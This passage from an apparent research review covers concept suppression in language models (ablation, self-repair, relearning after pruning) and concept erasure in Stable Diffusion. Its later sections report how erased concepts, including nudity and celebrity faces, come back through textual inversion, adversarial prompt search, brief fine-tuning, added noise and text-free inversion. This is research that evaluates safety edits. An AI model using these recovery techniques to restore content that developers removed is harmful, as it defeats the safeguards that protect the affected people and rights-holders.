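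Groups of features also worked better than single ones. When the researchers used only the most influential feature for each country, swaps succeeded 83% of the time rather than 96%, so one feature doesn't hold the whole concept. Even a group may miss some of it. Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders, a related tool that imitates part of each layer's computation. For some prompts, they could switch off nearly all the most active features without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to information that the transcoder doesn't capture, which passes through the model unchanged.

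A substitute doesn't have to be similar in meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the model had represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

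"Habit" is unrelated in meaning to "rabbit", but it rhymes with "grab it", and the model wrote a new line that led sensibly to it. As with the capitals, the ablation removed one candidate and left the task's requirements in place, but here the main requirement was a rhyme. The experiment also shows that suppressing a word can change the words before it if the model has planned ahead. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used simpler steering methods to change the rhyme in many other models. Their result supports the claim about planning more than any general rule about what replaces a suppressed word.

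### When the rest of the network makes up for the loss

Ablating a component sometimes changes the model's answer much less than the component's importance would suggest, apparently because other components compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It is evidence of redundancy rather than redirection, because the model still gives its original answer.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts the main reports of self-repair, in which a model compensates for an ablated component. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, some attention heads supply the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. When researchers ablated those heads, backup heads supplied the name, and heads that had been working against that name became weaker. Another team found that later layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, compensated for ablated earlier ones, and called this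 the Hydra effect. A later study traced some of the compensation to neurons that normally oppose an earlier component and stop doing so once it is gone. It concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent compensation after an ablation comes from components that were already active in the intact model, where they pushed against the answer. Removing the part they respond to reduces that opposition, so they seem to step in. The amount of compensation a researcher sees then depends on how far the ablation moved the signal, which most studies don't control.

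They call this the dose. Suppose that a neuron helps a model judge whether statements are true, and that its activation is 4 for a true statement and 1 for a false version of the same statement. The midpoint, 2.5, carries no information about which is which. Ahmad and colleagues measure any new value x for the neuron on the scale

λ = 2(m − x)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the activation for the paired statement minus the original activation, here 1 − 4 = −3. The untouched neuron has λ = 1, the midpoint has λ = 0, and swapping in the value for the false statement gives λ = −1. Setting the neuron to zero, which sounds like simple deletion, gives λ = −1.67. That is a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement itself produces. If the two activations had been 4 and 3, setting the neuron to zero would give λ = −7. A researcher who deletes the same neuron across many prompts therefore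 applies a different dose to each one.

The researchers applied controlled doses in four open models that had to judge factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then measured how much each of many later components contributed to the verdict, and found that the contribution followed a nearly straight line:

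contribution = c + γλ.

A component with a negative γ acts as a counterweight, contributing more as the signal falls. If c = 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 when the signal is reversed. If we compare only the intact model with an ablated one, a dormant component seems to have started compensating for the ablation, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

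Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, and the other 16 moved in the same direction as the ablated neurons. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A straight line should have fitted poorly if components stayed inactive until the signal was lost and then switched on. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

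The evidence covers true-or-false verdicts and the GPT-2 naming task, and the straight line holds only for doses between 1 and −1. The researchers also chose components whose effect on words for truth or falsity was easy to read from the weights, so the share of counterweights may differ in whole networks. Within those limits, the result gives good reason to doubt that a network detects damage and repairs it. Developers still face a practical problem, because a model can keep much of its original behaviour after an ablation whether other components respond to the loss or were already acting as counterweights.

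Steering strength also affects how to interpret the experiments on meaning. A sparse autoencoder feature is usually at zero when its concept is absent, so switching it off often amounts to setting λ = −1, which gives the feature the value it would have for a text without the concept. Subtracting a large fixed vector can overshoot that value, as it did for the sentences about France. Strange output after heavy steering may therefore come from an activation that no natural text produces, rather than from related concepts replacing the suppressed one.

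### When the concept returns after retraining

Self-repair happens immediately, without changes to the model's remaining weights. A network can also recover through further training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in small models they had trained to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, permanently set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task.

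Pruning lowered the overall score of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. Retraining it for two passes through the training data brought the score back to 0.915. The neurons most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layer before pruning, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier.

Many of the neurons that took over the pruned concept had previously responded to similar concepts. One neuron in the fifth layer originally responded to words including "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two passes it responded most to "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight passes "Bronze" was back among its top five, so it had acquired the pruned concept while keeping some of its old one. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a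 tendency. In DistilGPT2, another small model, most neurons kept similar concepts whether or not they had taken on place names.

This experiment doesn't show that the concept survived the pruning, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and the model could have learned them again from scratch. Telling whether the concept survived or was relearned would require a comparison with a model that had never learned to label places. The pruning was also far from specific to place names, since it cut DistilBERT's score by about 95% for place names and 96% for all names. In DistilGPT2, pruning the neurons tied to place names lowered the overall score from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

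Lo and colleagues found that the network rebuilt the ability in neurons whose old roles were similar to their new ones. The retrained model labelled place names as places again rather than producing a related concept instead. The result shows that a network has spare capacity to relearn what it lost, and that neurons with related roles may be a convenient place to do it. It gives no evidence that a model redirects its answers to related concepts while the original is suppressed.

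## What Stable Diffusion draws after a concept is erased

Unlike steering and ablation, concept erasure changes the weights, so every copy of the edited model has the change. Researchers have developed many erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Its first version came with a filter for sexual images, which users could easily disable because they also had the code. Editing the existing weights takes minutes, whereas training a new version on filtered images took 150,000 hours of processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023).

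### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion draws by removing noise. In training, its network learns to predict random noise that has been added to images. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats these steps, often 50 times. It works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

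A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Cross-attention layers then connect the words to regions of the picture. Each layer multiplies an embedding c by two weight matrices to get a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c. For the prompt "a church by a lake", the key for "church" determines which regions respond to the word, and the value determines what the word contributes there.

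The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it. The program exaggerates the difference between them, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = ε(x, t) + α[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)].

Here x is the noisy picture, t is the step, c is the prompt, and α is a number greater than 1. Suppose that, for one of the numbers in the picture, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With α = 3, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1.

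A church can therefore disappear from the output because the network has become worse at drawing churches or because the word "church" no longer guides it towards them.

### Methods that redirect the prompt

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, reverses the guidance. It trains the model so that its prediction for the prompt "church" becomes

ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)],

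where a frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions and η sets the strength. In the example, η = 1 gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7. That is as far below 0.2 as the original was above it, so the word now pushes the picture away from churches as strongly as it used to pull it towards them.

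The method has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the target. ESD-u changes the other layers and also affects prompts that don't mention the target. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' styles lost some of their Van Gogh-like features. They found little of this with ESD-x. When they erased modern artists' styles, the edited model still drew the scene the prompt described, but without the artist's style.

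ESD moves the model away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to map target concepts to completely unrelated ones. Other methods specify a replacement, called an anchor. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to treat "Van Gogh painting" as "painting" and "Grumpy Cat" as "cat". Their method changes the model's weights and is not ablation in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

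Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does something similar without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for a new matrix W that sends each target's embedding to the anchor's old output and leaves the outputs for a list of preserved concepts as they were. They minimise

Σ_E ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc − W_old c‖²,

where E is the set of concepts to erase, c* is the anchor for each one, and P is the set to preserve. Because this is a sum of squares, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

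W = (Σ_E W_old c* cᵀ + Σ_P W_old c cᵀ)(Σ_E c cᵀ + Σ_P c cᵀ)⁻¹.

The same formula applies to the keys and the values, and the whole edit takes less than a minute. The researchers used "art" as the anchor to erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, and an empty prompt to erase nudity.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write the goal of all such methods as one formula. The developer looks for the change in weights Δ that minimises

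D(f_{W+Δ}(c_t), f_W(a)) + λD(f_{W+Δ}(C_r), f_W(C_r)).

W now stands for all the original weights, f for the model's behaviour and D for a measure of difference. The first term is small when the edited model responds to the target c_t as the original responded to the anchor a. The second is small when its responses to other concepts C_r haven't changed, and λ sets the weight given to this second term.

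The formula is designed to redirect the model from the target to the anchor, and nothing in it requires the model to lose what it has learned about the target. A program that replaced the word "church" with "castle" in every prompt would make both terms zero while leaving everything the network had learned about churches intact. So when an erased model draws the anchor, we can tell that the optimisation worked, but not whether the concept is gone.

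The choice of anchor also affects how well the target disappears. Zhang and colleagues kept the erasure method fixed and tried five types of anchor on ten concepts. Anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least, because they let some of its features through. Unrelated anchors suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept from the same category that lacks the target's defining features, such as a different breed when the target is a breed of dog. It makes sense that an anchor can be too close to the target or too far from it, but the researchers designed both the score for this compromise and a method that selects sibling anchors, so others need to confirm the ranking.

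The choice of anchor mattered more for some concepts than for others. Zhang and colleagues studied 100 artistic styles, 100 celebrities and 100 objects, and copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original to see how much of the target each layer suppressed. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the suppression, and the erasure succeeded with most anchors. For styles and objects, the effect was spread over more layers, and erasure often failed when the anchor was poorly chosen. "Dog" was harder to erase consistently than "corgi".

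### Methods that act on the target's images

Gradient ascent, which needs no anchor, makes the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a reproduction of work by Kumari and colleagues, notes that this simple approach gives poor results when the aim is to produce a chosen anchor.

Task vectors get to a similar place indirectly. A developer first trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original:

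θ_erased = θ − β(θ_trained − θ).

Here θ is the weights and β is the strength of the edit. The subtraction doesn't depend on how a user words the prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) found that this made the erasure more robust to unexpected inputs than methods that condition it on a prompt, though the subtraction can also affect the rest of the model.

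Two other methods are designed to resist attempts to get around the erasure. RECE makes a closed-form edit like UCE's, calculates an embedding that still brings the target back, edits that too, and repeats. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) ran RECE for three rounds. STEREO searches for inputs that restore the target, then fine-tunes the model against those inputs.

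### Avoidance and destruction

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues compared seven erasure methods: UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, RECE, STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent. They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and generated more than 100,000 images. Ten of the concepts were objects: a church, an airliner, a garbage truck, a parachute, a cassette player, a chainsaw, a French horn, a golf ball, a spaniel and a tench (a freshwater fish). The other three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

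The researchers propose two ways in which erasure could work. Both are easiest to see in the rule that connects a prompt c to a picture x:

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) × P(c | x).

P(x) is how likely the model is to draw picture x with no prompt, and P(c | x) is how well x fits prompt c. In avoidance, the edit diverts the guidance, which corresponds to P(c | x), but the model can still draw churches. In destruction, the guidance stays intact but P(x) falls for pictures of churches, so the model is unlikely to draw one under any prompt.

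Avoidance conceals a concept. Destruction comes closer to removing it, but can go too far, as unlearning did in Kaleem's language models, and make churches less likely than in a model that never saw one. Lu and colleagues had no version of Stable Diffusion trained without churches, so they compared the edited models with one another and sometimes with the original.

Their main measure, which covers only the ten objects, is the share of pictures for which an image classifier's top prediction is the target. For the styles, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. When they simply asked for the target by name, every method looked successful, with recognisable targets in at most 4.4% of pictures.

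### Searching for another way to ask

Textual inversion is a way to find an input that makes a model draw a given subject. It freezes the weights, takes some pictures of the subject, and trains a single new word embedding v to minimise the usual error in predicting noise:

v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε(x, v, t)‖².

The user can then put v* into a prompt as if it were a word. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that users couldn't circumvent ESD even if they had the weights. In August, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reported that learned embeddings brought back erased concepts for all seven erasure methods tested, without changing the weights.

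Lu and colleagues trained each embedding on 100 pictures for 3,000 steps. They also used UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that searches for adversarial text to add to the prompt. The last column below gives the edited models' accuracy on the concepts the researchers had not erased.

| Method | Target asked for by name | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
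| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

Erased concepts returned most often under UCE, in the majority of pictures, and least often under gradient ascent, where they remained as rare as before. But the gradient-ascent model also drew other things much less reliably. RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk's search for adversarial text fairly well, but textual inversion still recovered its erased concepts more than half the time. Testing with UnlearnDiffAtk alone would therefore have made RECE look much more effective.

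The 71.2% doesn't prove that UCE left the concept intact, because the new embedding may supply some of the target itself, the same problem that Feng and colleagues found with optimised strings. Textual inversion began as a way to teach image generators subjects they didn't know. The 0.6% for gradient ascent shows that the procedure doesn't work on every model, but it may have failed there because the model was too damaged to draw much of anything from a new embedding. The test lacked a control model that had never learned the target but could draw everything else well.

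Users may be able to recover an erased concept without an optimised embedding. Closed-form erasure methods usually represent the target by a few short prompts that name it. According to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, paraphrases that evoke the concept without naming it consistently bypass these edits. An ordinary paraphrase contains much less information about the target than an embedding trained on pictures of it, so its success is better evidence that the model still had the concept.

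### Keeping the prompt and changing the drawing process

Lu and colleagues also tried to recover the erased concepts with the original prompt. In one probe, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. In another, they added extra noise at every step so that the edited model could reach images it would normally miss.

| Method | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise |
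|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vectors | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Surprisingly, STEREO drew the target in about a fifth of the pictures when it took over from the original model after ten steps, even though it had resisted both searches. Its training had targeted text inputs, not unfinished pictures. Another possible explanation is that ten steps are enough for the original model to outline a church, which even a model that had never learned about churches might turn into something a classifier would label as one. Gradient ascent drew the target in only 3.2% of pictures, but again, that model was worse at drawing in general.

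The noise probe is useful because it contains no information about the target. For UCE, switching to a common sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produced recognisable targets in 18.3% of pictures, and stronger noise raised this to 21.9%. For ESD-u, the figures were 13.8% and 27.7%. With the stronger noise, the researchers generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the target, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Even so, the pictures must have come from knowledge still in the edited weights, since the noise was random and the prompt was the one the developers had tried to disable. This is the study's strongest evidence that UCE and ESD conceal their targets.

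A further probe trains a small classifier to detect the target in noisy latents, then uses it to steer each step towards pictures it would classify as the target. Paper Notes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a machine-written summary of the study, gives recovery rates of 45.6% for UCE, 30.2% for task vectors, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Combining the classifier with extra noise raised these to 75.6%, 35.1%, 20.3% and 4.1%. Task vectors had resisted textual inversion, so the classifier seems to have reached something the learned embeddings didn't. But the classifier had learned from pictures what the target looks like, and may have added some of that information to the images.

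The inpainting probe is the hardest to interpret. The researchers took a picture of the target, blanked out a square in the middle covering about 19% of the area (225 by 225 pixels out of 512 by 512), and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier recognised the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. This small drop may not mean that the methods removed little, because the classifier saw the whole picture and could often have recognised a church from the roof and walls around the gap.

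CLIP scores are more useful for this probe because the researchers computed them only inside the square. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. All the edited models filled the square with something less like the target than the unedited model did, but their order differs from the other probes. ESD-u, which counts as avoidance in the other tests, scored better (lower) than gradient ascent. It's unclear what a patch of plausible sky or wall would score, so we can't tell from these scores how much of a church any of the models drew.

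Lu and colleagues conclude that most current methods make the model avoid a concept rather than destroy its knowledge of it. The evidence for this is good for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, because textual inversion, unfinished pictures and random noise all recovered the erased concepts. RECE mostly follows the same pattern. Gradient ascent is the method most likely to destroy the knowledge. STEREO and task vectors don't fit neatly into either group, and the researchers accept that the division isn't absolute.

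### What appears in the target's place

Lu and colleagues found that models that had lost churches tended to draw something close to a church, while models that hid them tended to draw something more arbitrary, the opposite of what one might expect. They saved each model at several stages of erasure, asked for the target by name at every stage, and followed how the pictures changed. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the target degraded gradually and the pictures settled on one fairly consistent nearby concept. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the change was more abrupt and the substitutes were varied, more like what the model draws with no prompt.

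The scores for the final pictures partly support this. When asked for the target by name, the gradient-ascent models almost never produced anything the classifier recognised, yet their pictures had the highest CLIP similarity to the target of all seven methods (24.3). Next were task vectors (23.1), UCE (22.4), ESD-x (21.1) and ESD-u (20.9). These gaps are small compared with the standard deviation within each method, which was about 3 to 5 points. STEREO is an exception, since it resisted most of the probes and had the lowest similarity (19.6).

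A simplified example shows why destroying a concept could lead the model to draw a related one. Suppose a model can draw only churches, castles and garbage trucks, and draws each equally often without a prompt. Suppose also that the fit with the word "church" is 0.9 for a church, 0.09 for a castle and 0.001 for a truck. Multiplying each object's fit by its probability without a prompt, as in the rule for P(x | c), gives the first row below. The other rows show what the model draws when a user asks for a church after different kinds of erasure.

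| Change to the model | Church | Castle | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| "Church" treated as an empty prompt | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "Church" treated as "castle" | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |
| Guidance reversed, as in ESD | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| Churches made 1,000 times less likely | 1% | 98% | 1% |

In the last row, the word still guides the model towards pictures that look like churches, but actual churches have become very unlikely, so the castle is the best remaining fit. Deng and colleagues saw something comparable when they switched off China in a language model and the model still answered with a capital city. Reversed guidance also penalises the castle, because it resembles a church, and favours the truck. *All but One* reports a consistent result, that ESD sends targets to unrelated concepts.

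The rows for "castle" as an anchor and for destroyed churches show almost the same output, although the first model can draw churches as well as ever and the second hardly can. So a nearby substitute doesn't by itself show that the target is hidden. Varied pictures aren't a reliable sign either, because they can result from the developer's settings. Lu and colleagues ran UCE with an empty prompt as its anchor, which should give varied pictures. If they had chosen "castle", the same method would probably have produced castles, and the noise and textual-inversion probes might still have recovered the churches.

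The finding about consistent substitutes is less secure than the recovery rates. It rests largely on comparing pictures by eye, only a few of the methods show it clearly, and it covers a single image generator. Even so, if just one method makes a concept hard to recover and the model consistently draws a related one instead, then a similar drawing is not enough to conclude that the model still has the concept. Gradient ascent appears to be such a method, though it also damaged the model's drawings of other things.

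## Recovering erased images, and the damage to neighbouring concepts

Anyone who downloads an edited image generator can train it further, which may bring back an erased concept even if no prompt can. Erasure can also spoil pictures of things the developer wanted to keep. The methods that are hardest to get around tend to do the most damage, but methods that erase a concept equally strongly can differ a lot in how much damage they do.

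### What fine-tuning brings back

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models in two ways. The first was DreamBooth, which people normally use to teach an image generator a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few pictures. The second, ESD-Attack, reversed ESD's training to push the model towards the erased concept. For the objects, they used an image classifier to count how many pictures showed the erased object.

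| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After ESD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Retraining the model to generate cassette players again took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. So neither ESD nor UCE prevents someone from restoring an erased concept by retraining the model.

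DreamBooth trains the model on examples of the concept, which makes it harder to tell whether the concept was still there. Some of the results look more like new learning than recovery. After DreamBooth, the UCE model drew recognisable chainsaws 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the original model. For Caravaggio's style, ESD had lowered a similarity score from 0.226 to 0.099, and DreamBooth raised it to 0.971, more than four times its original value. The training examples must account for some of that improvement over the original model. DreamBooth had the opposite effect on golf balls, reducing the share of pictures that showed them from 68.5% after UCE to 15%.

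ESD-Attack would be the better test if the erased model supplied its own training signal. Liu and Zhang's discussion suggests that it did, but their formula leaves open whether the erased model was instead trained to imitate the original model, which could still draw everything. The results fit the second possibility rather well. ESD reverses the model's response to the target's name, so if the erased model had supplied the signal, training should have strengthened that reversed response and lowered accuracy further. Instead, accuracy returned to within four points of the original for nine of the ten objects.

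In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) recovered several erased concepts at once using only three pictures of each. They first erased English springers, French horns, golf balls and parachutes together, using UCE, RECE and SPEED, a newer method that tries to restrict its edits to directions that don't affect other concepts. The original model drew these four objects recognisably 97% of the time on average. That fell to almost zero after UCE and RECE and to 11% after SPEED. LURE brought it back to 97% for UCE, 87% for RECE and 99% for SPEED.

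A filter accounts for some of this success. While LURE generates an image, a second network checks whether it is moving towards the requested concept, and LURE accepts only the images that pass. The filter probably explains why LURE also improved on the original model for concepts that had not been erased. For example, the score for cassette players rose from 70.6% in the original model to 80.6% after recovery from UCE. In a separate trial with three erased concepts, removing the filter lowered the recovery rate for tenches from 69.6% to 36.2%, and for parachutes from 95.8% to 78.2%.

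Even so, three photographs are very few for teaching a model what a springer looks like, so the recovery is somewhat better evidence that knowledge survived. Sun and colleagues also measured FID, a distance between two sets of images that is lower when they match in realism and variety. For springers, it fell from 244 after UCE to 33 after recovery. A model that had only memorised the three photographs would have scored badly, because its 500 test pictures would all have looked alike. But a model never trained on springers might still generalise from three photographs if it had been trained on many other dogs.

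Unlike Lee and colleagues' test on Korean, neither study included a control model that had never learned the target. So we know that the erased concepts take little fine-tuning to restore, but not how much of each one the model learned from the fine-tuning.

### Recovery without a prompt

Text-free inversion tests an edited model without changing its weights or using a text prompt. It works backwards from a finished picture to the starting noise that would lead to it. If the edited model can draw a Van Gogh from that noise with an empty prompt, it has kept some ability to draw in his style, even if prompts that name him no longer produce it.

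*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this test, called TINA+, to its own erasure method and to older ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the target appeared. AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains the model to resist inputs that restore the target.

| Model | Van Gogh, asked for by name | Van Gogh, text-free | Taylor Swift, text-free | Nudity, text-free |
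|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 76% | 100% | 42% |
| ESD | 2% | 60% | 96% | 39% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 68% | not tested | 45% |
| STEREO | 0% | 46% | 94% | 48% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The STEREO result for Taylor Swift is the most striking. Six attacks that searched for prompts or embeddings never recovered her face, but text-free inversion recovered it in 94% of cases. Lu and colleagues had found that STEREO resisted most of their probes, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on the method used to look for the target.

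As with the learned embeddings, some of what the test recovers may come from the test itself rather than from the model. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the finished latent, so it can carry a lot of information about the picture it came from. The recovery rates give some reason to suspect this. Of the eight older methods tested on Van Gogh, seven scored between 60% and 74%, close to the original model's 76%, although they change the model in quite different ways. We would expect such similar scores if all seven had left the style intact, but also if the noise supplied most of it.

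VisualErase's result of zero is slightly useful because it shows that text-free inversion can fail on a model that, unlike the gradient-ascent one, still draws well. But VisualErase trains a model to turn Van Goghs into realistic pictures even without a prompt. A model that had never been trained on Van Goghs would not have learned to do this, and might reproduce one from the right noise. Text-free inversion therefore shows that the older methods left models able to draw the target, but it is weaker evidence that the models remembered it without help.

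### What erasure misses and what it spoils

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) studied concepts related to the erased one. They sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 categories and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to produce 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car". They tested six erasure methods, including UCE, RECE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, generating four images per prompt.

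Models could still draw most of the objects in a category after the category was erased. When the researchers erased "electronic", they tested prompts for laptops, televisions, phones, keyboards, computer mice and remote controls. A classifier still recognised something electronic in 79% to 81% of the pictures, compared with 86% before. For vehicles, the rate was 92% to 95%, compared with 96% before. The rate fell furthest for kitchen and indoor objects, to between 57% and 66%.

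Saha and colleagues describe this as evasion, which is fair if the developer wanted no electronic devices at all. But the methods targeted the word "electronic", which a prompt for a laptop doesn't contain. The model presumably learned what a laptop is from pictures of laptops, and few of their captions would have included that word. A developer who wants to erase a category therefore can't rely on targeting the category's name.

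Similarly, all the methods suppressed "a bird", but the models still drew a bird when given the more specific prompt "a red bird". Across all the objects and their variants of size, colour and material, the target appeared in 23% to 34% of pictures after erasure. Erasing an object's 63 variants one after another suppressed it better than erasing them all at once.

The same methods also damaged concepts that they should have left alone. Erasing "cup" reduced recognisable cups from 92% of pictures to between 8% and 10%, but it also reduced wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Concepts closer to the target were damaged more. Average accuracy across everything the developer would have wanted to keep fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. An eraser can therefore miss some versions of its target, such as a red bird, and still damage related concepts, such as wine glasses.

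Attributes of the erased object also moved to other objects. Saha and colleagues erased an object, such as a bench, then asked for a picture of it with something else, such as a wooden bench and a bird. Some models drew a wooden bird. The second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards. This is redirection, but not to a concept close in meaning to a bench. The prompt still contained the word "wooden", and the bird was the only object left to apply it to. An unedited model might do the same if the prompt omitted the word "bench", so a comparison with that prompt would show how much of the effect comes from erasure.

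### Overlap between a concept and its neighbours

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that better engineering can't fully avoid this damage, because related concepts share parts of the model's internal representation. They measured the sharing in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each prompt, they averaged the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through the drawing process to get a single point. The region R for a concept contains the points for all prompts that make the model draw it, together with everything within a small distance ρ of those points. The overlap of a target concept is

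κ = volume of R_target that other concepts' regions also cover ÷ volume of R_target.

A value of 0 means the target shares no space with other concepts, and 1 means it shares all of its space. Nobody can compute such volumes directly, so the researchers took 50 prompts per concept and counted the share of the target's points that had a neighbour's point close by, meaning no farther away than the median distance between two of the target's own points. Dog scored 0.89 and castle 0.27.

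The bound on erasure is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model draws the target. The disturbance to other concepts, γ, is the average distance the edit moves their activations. L is the most the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit. In words, the more thoroughly a developer erases a concept, and the more space it shares with other concepts, the further the edit must move their activations.

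After suppression, a prompt that used to produce a dog must do so with probability at most ε, so the probability must fall by at least 1 − ε. Since the probability can change by at most L per unit of movement in the activations, the activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts lie in the same region, their activations move as well, so the average movement for those concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

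Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by varying ordinary prompts. For complete erasure (ε = 0), the smallest possible average movement is then 0.89/0.174 = 5.1 for dog and 0.27/0.174 = 1.6 for castle. The minimum for dog is 3.3 times the minimum for castle, whatever the true value of L. STEREO's actual edits had a similar ratio of 3.4, measured in another layer with different units, where they moved the activations of dog's neighbours by 257 on average and those of castle's neighbours by 76. The other four methods measured this way had ratios between 1.7 and 2.6.

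The pictures also showed a difference. Neighbour preservation is the rate at which a classifier recognises neighbouring concepts after erasure, as a percentage of the rate before. SEOT, in the table below, adjusts the prompt's embeddings while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Method | Dog: target gone when named | Dog: neighbours preserved | Castle: target gone when named | Castle: neighbours preserved |
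|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75% | 93.5 | 88% | 83.0 |
| SEOT | 68% | 84.2 | 98% | 98.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96% | 63.1 | 100% | 83.1 |
| STEREO | 100% | 1.8 | 100% | 32.0 |

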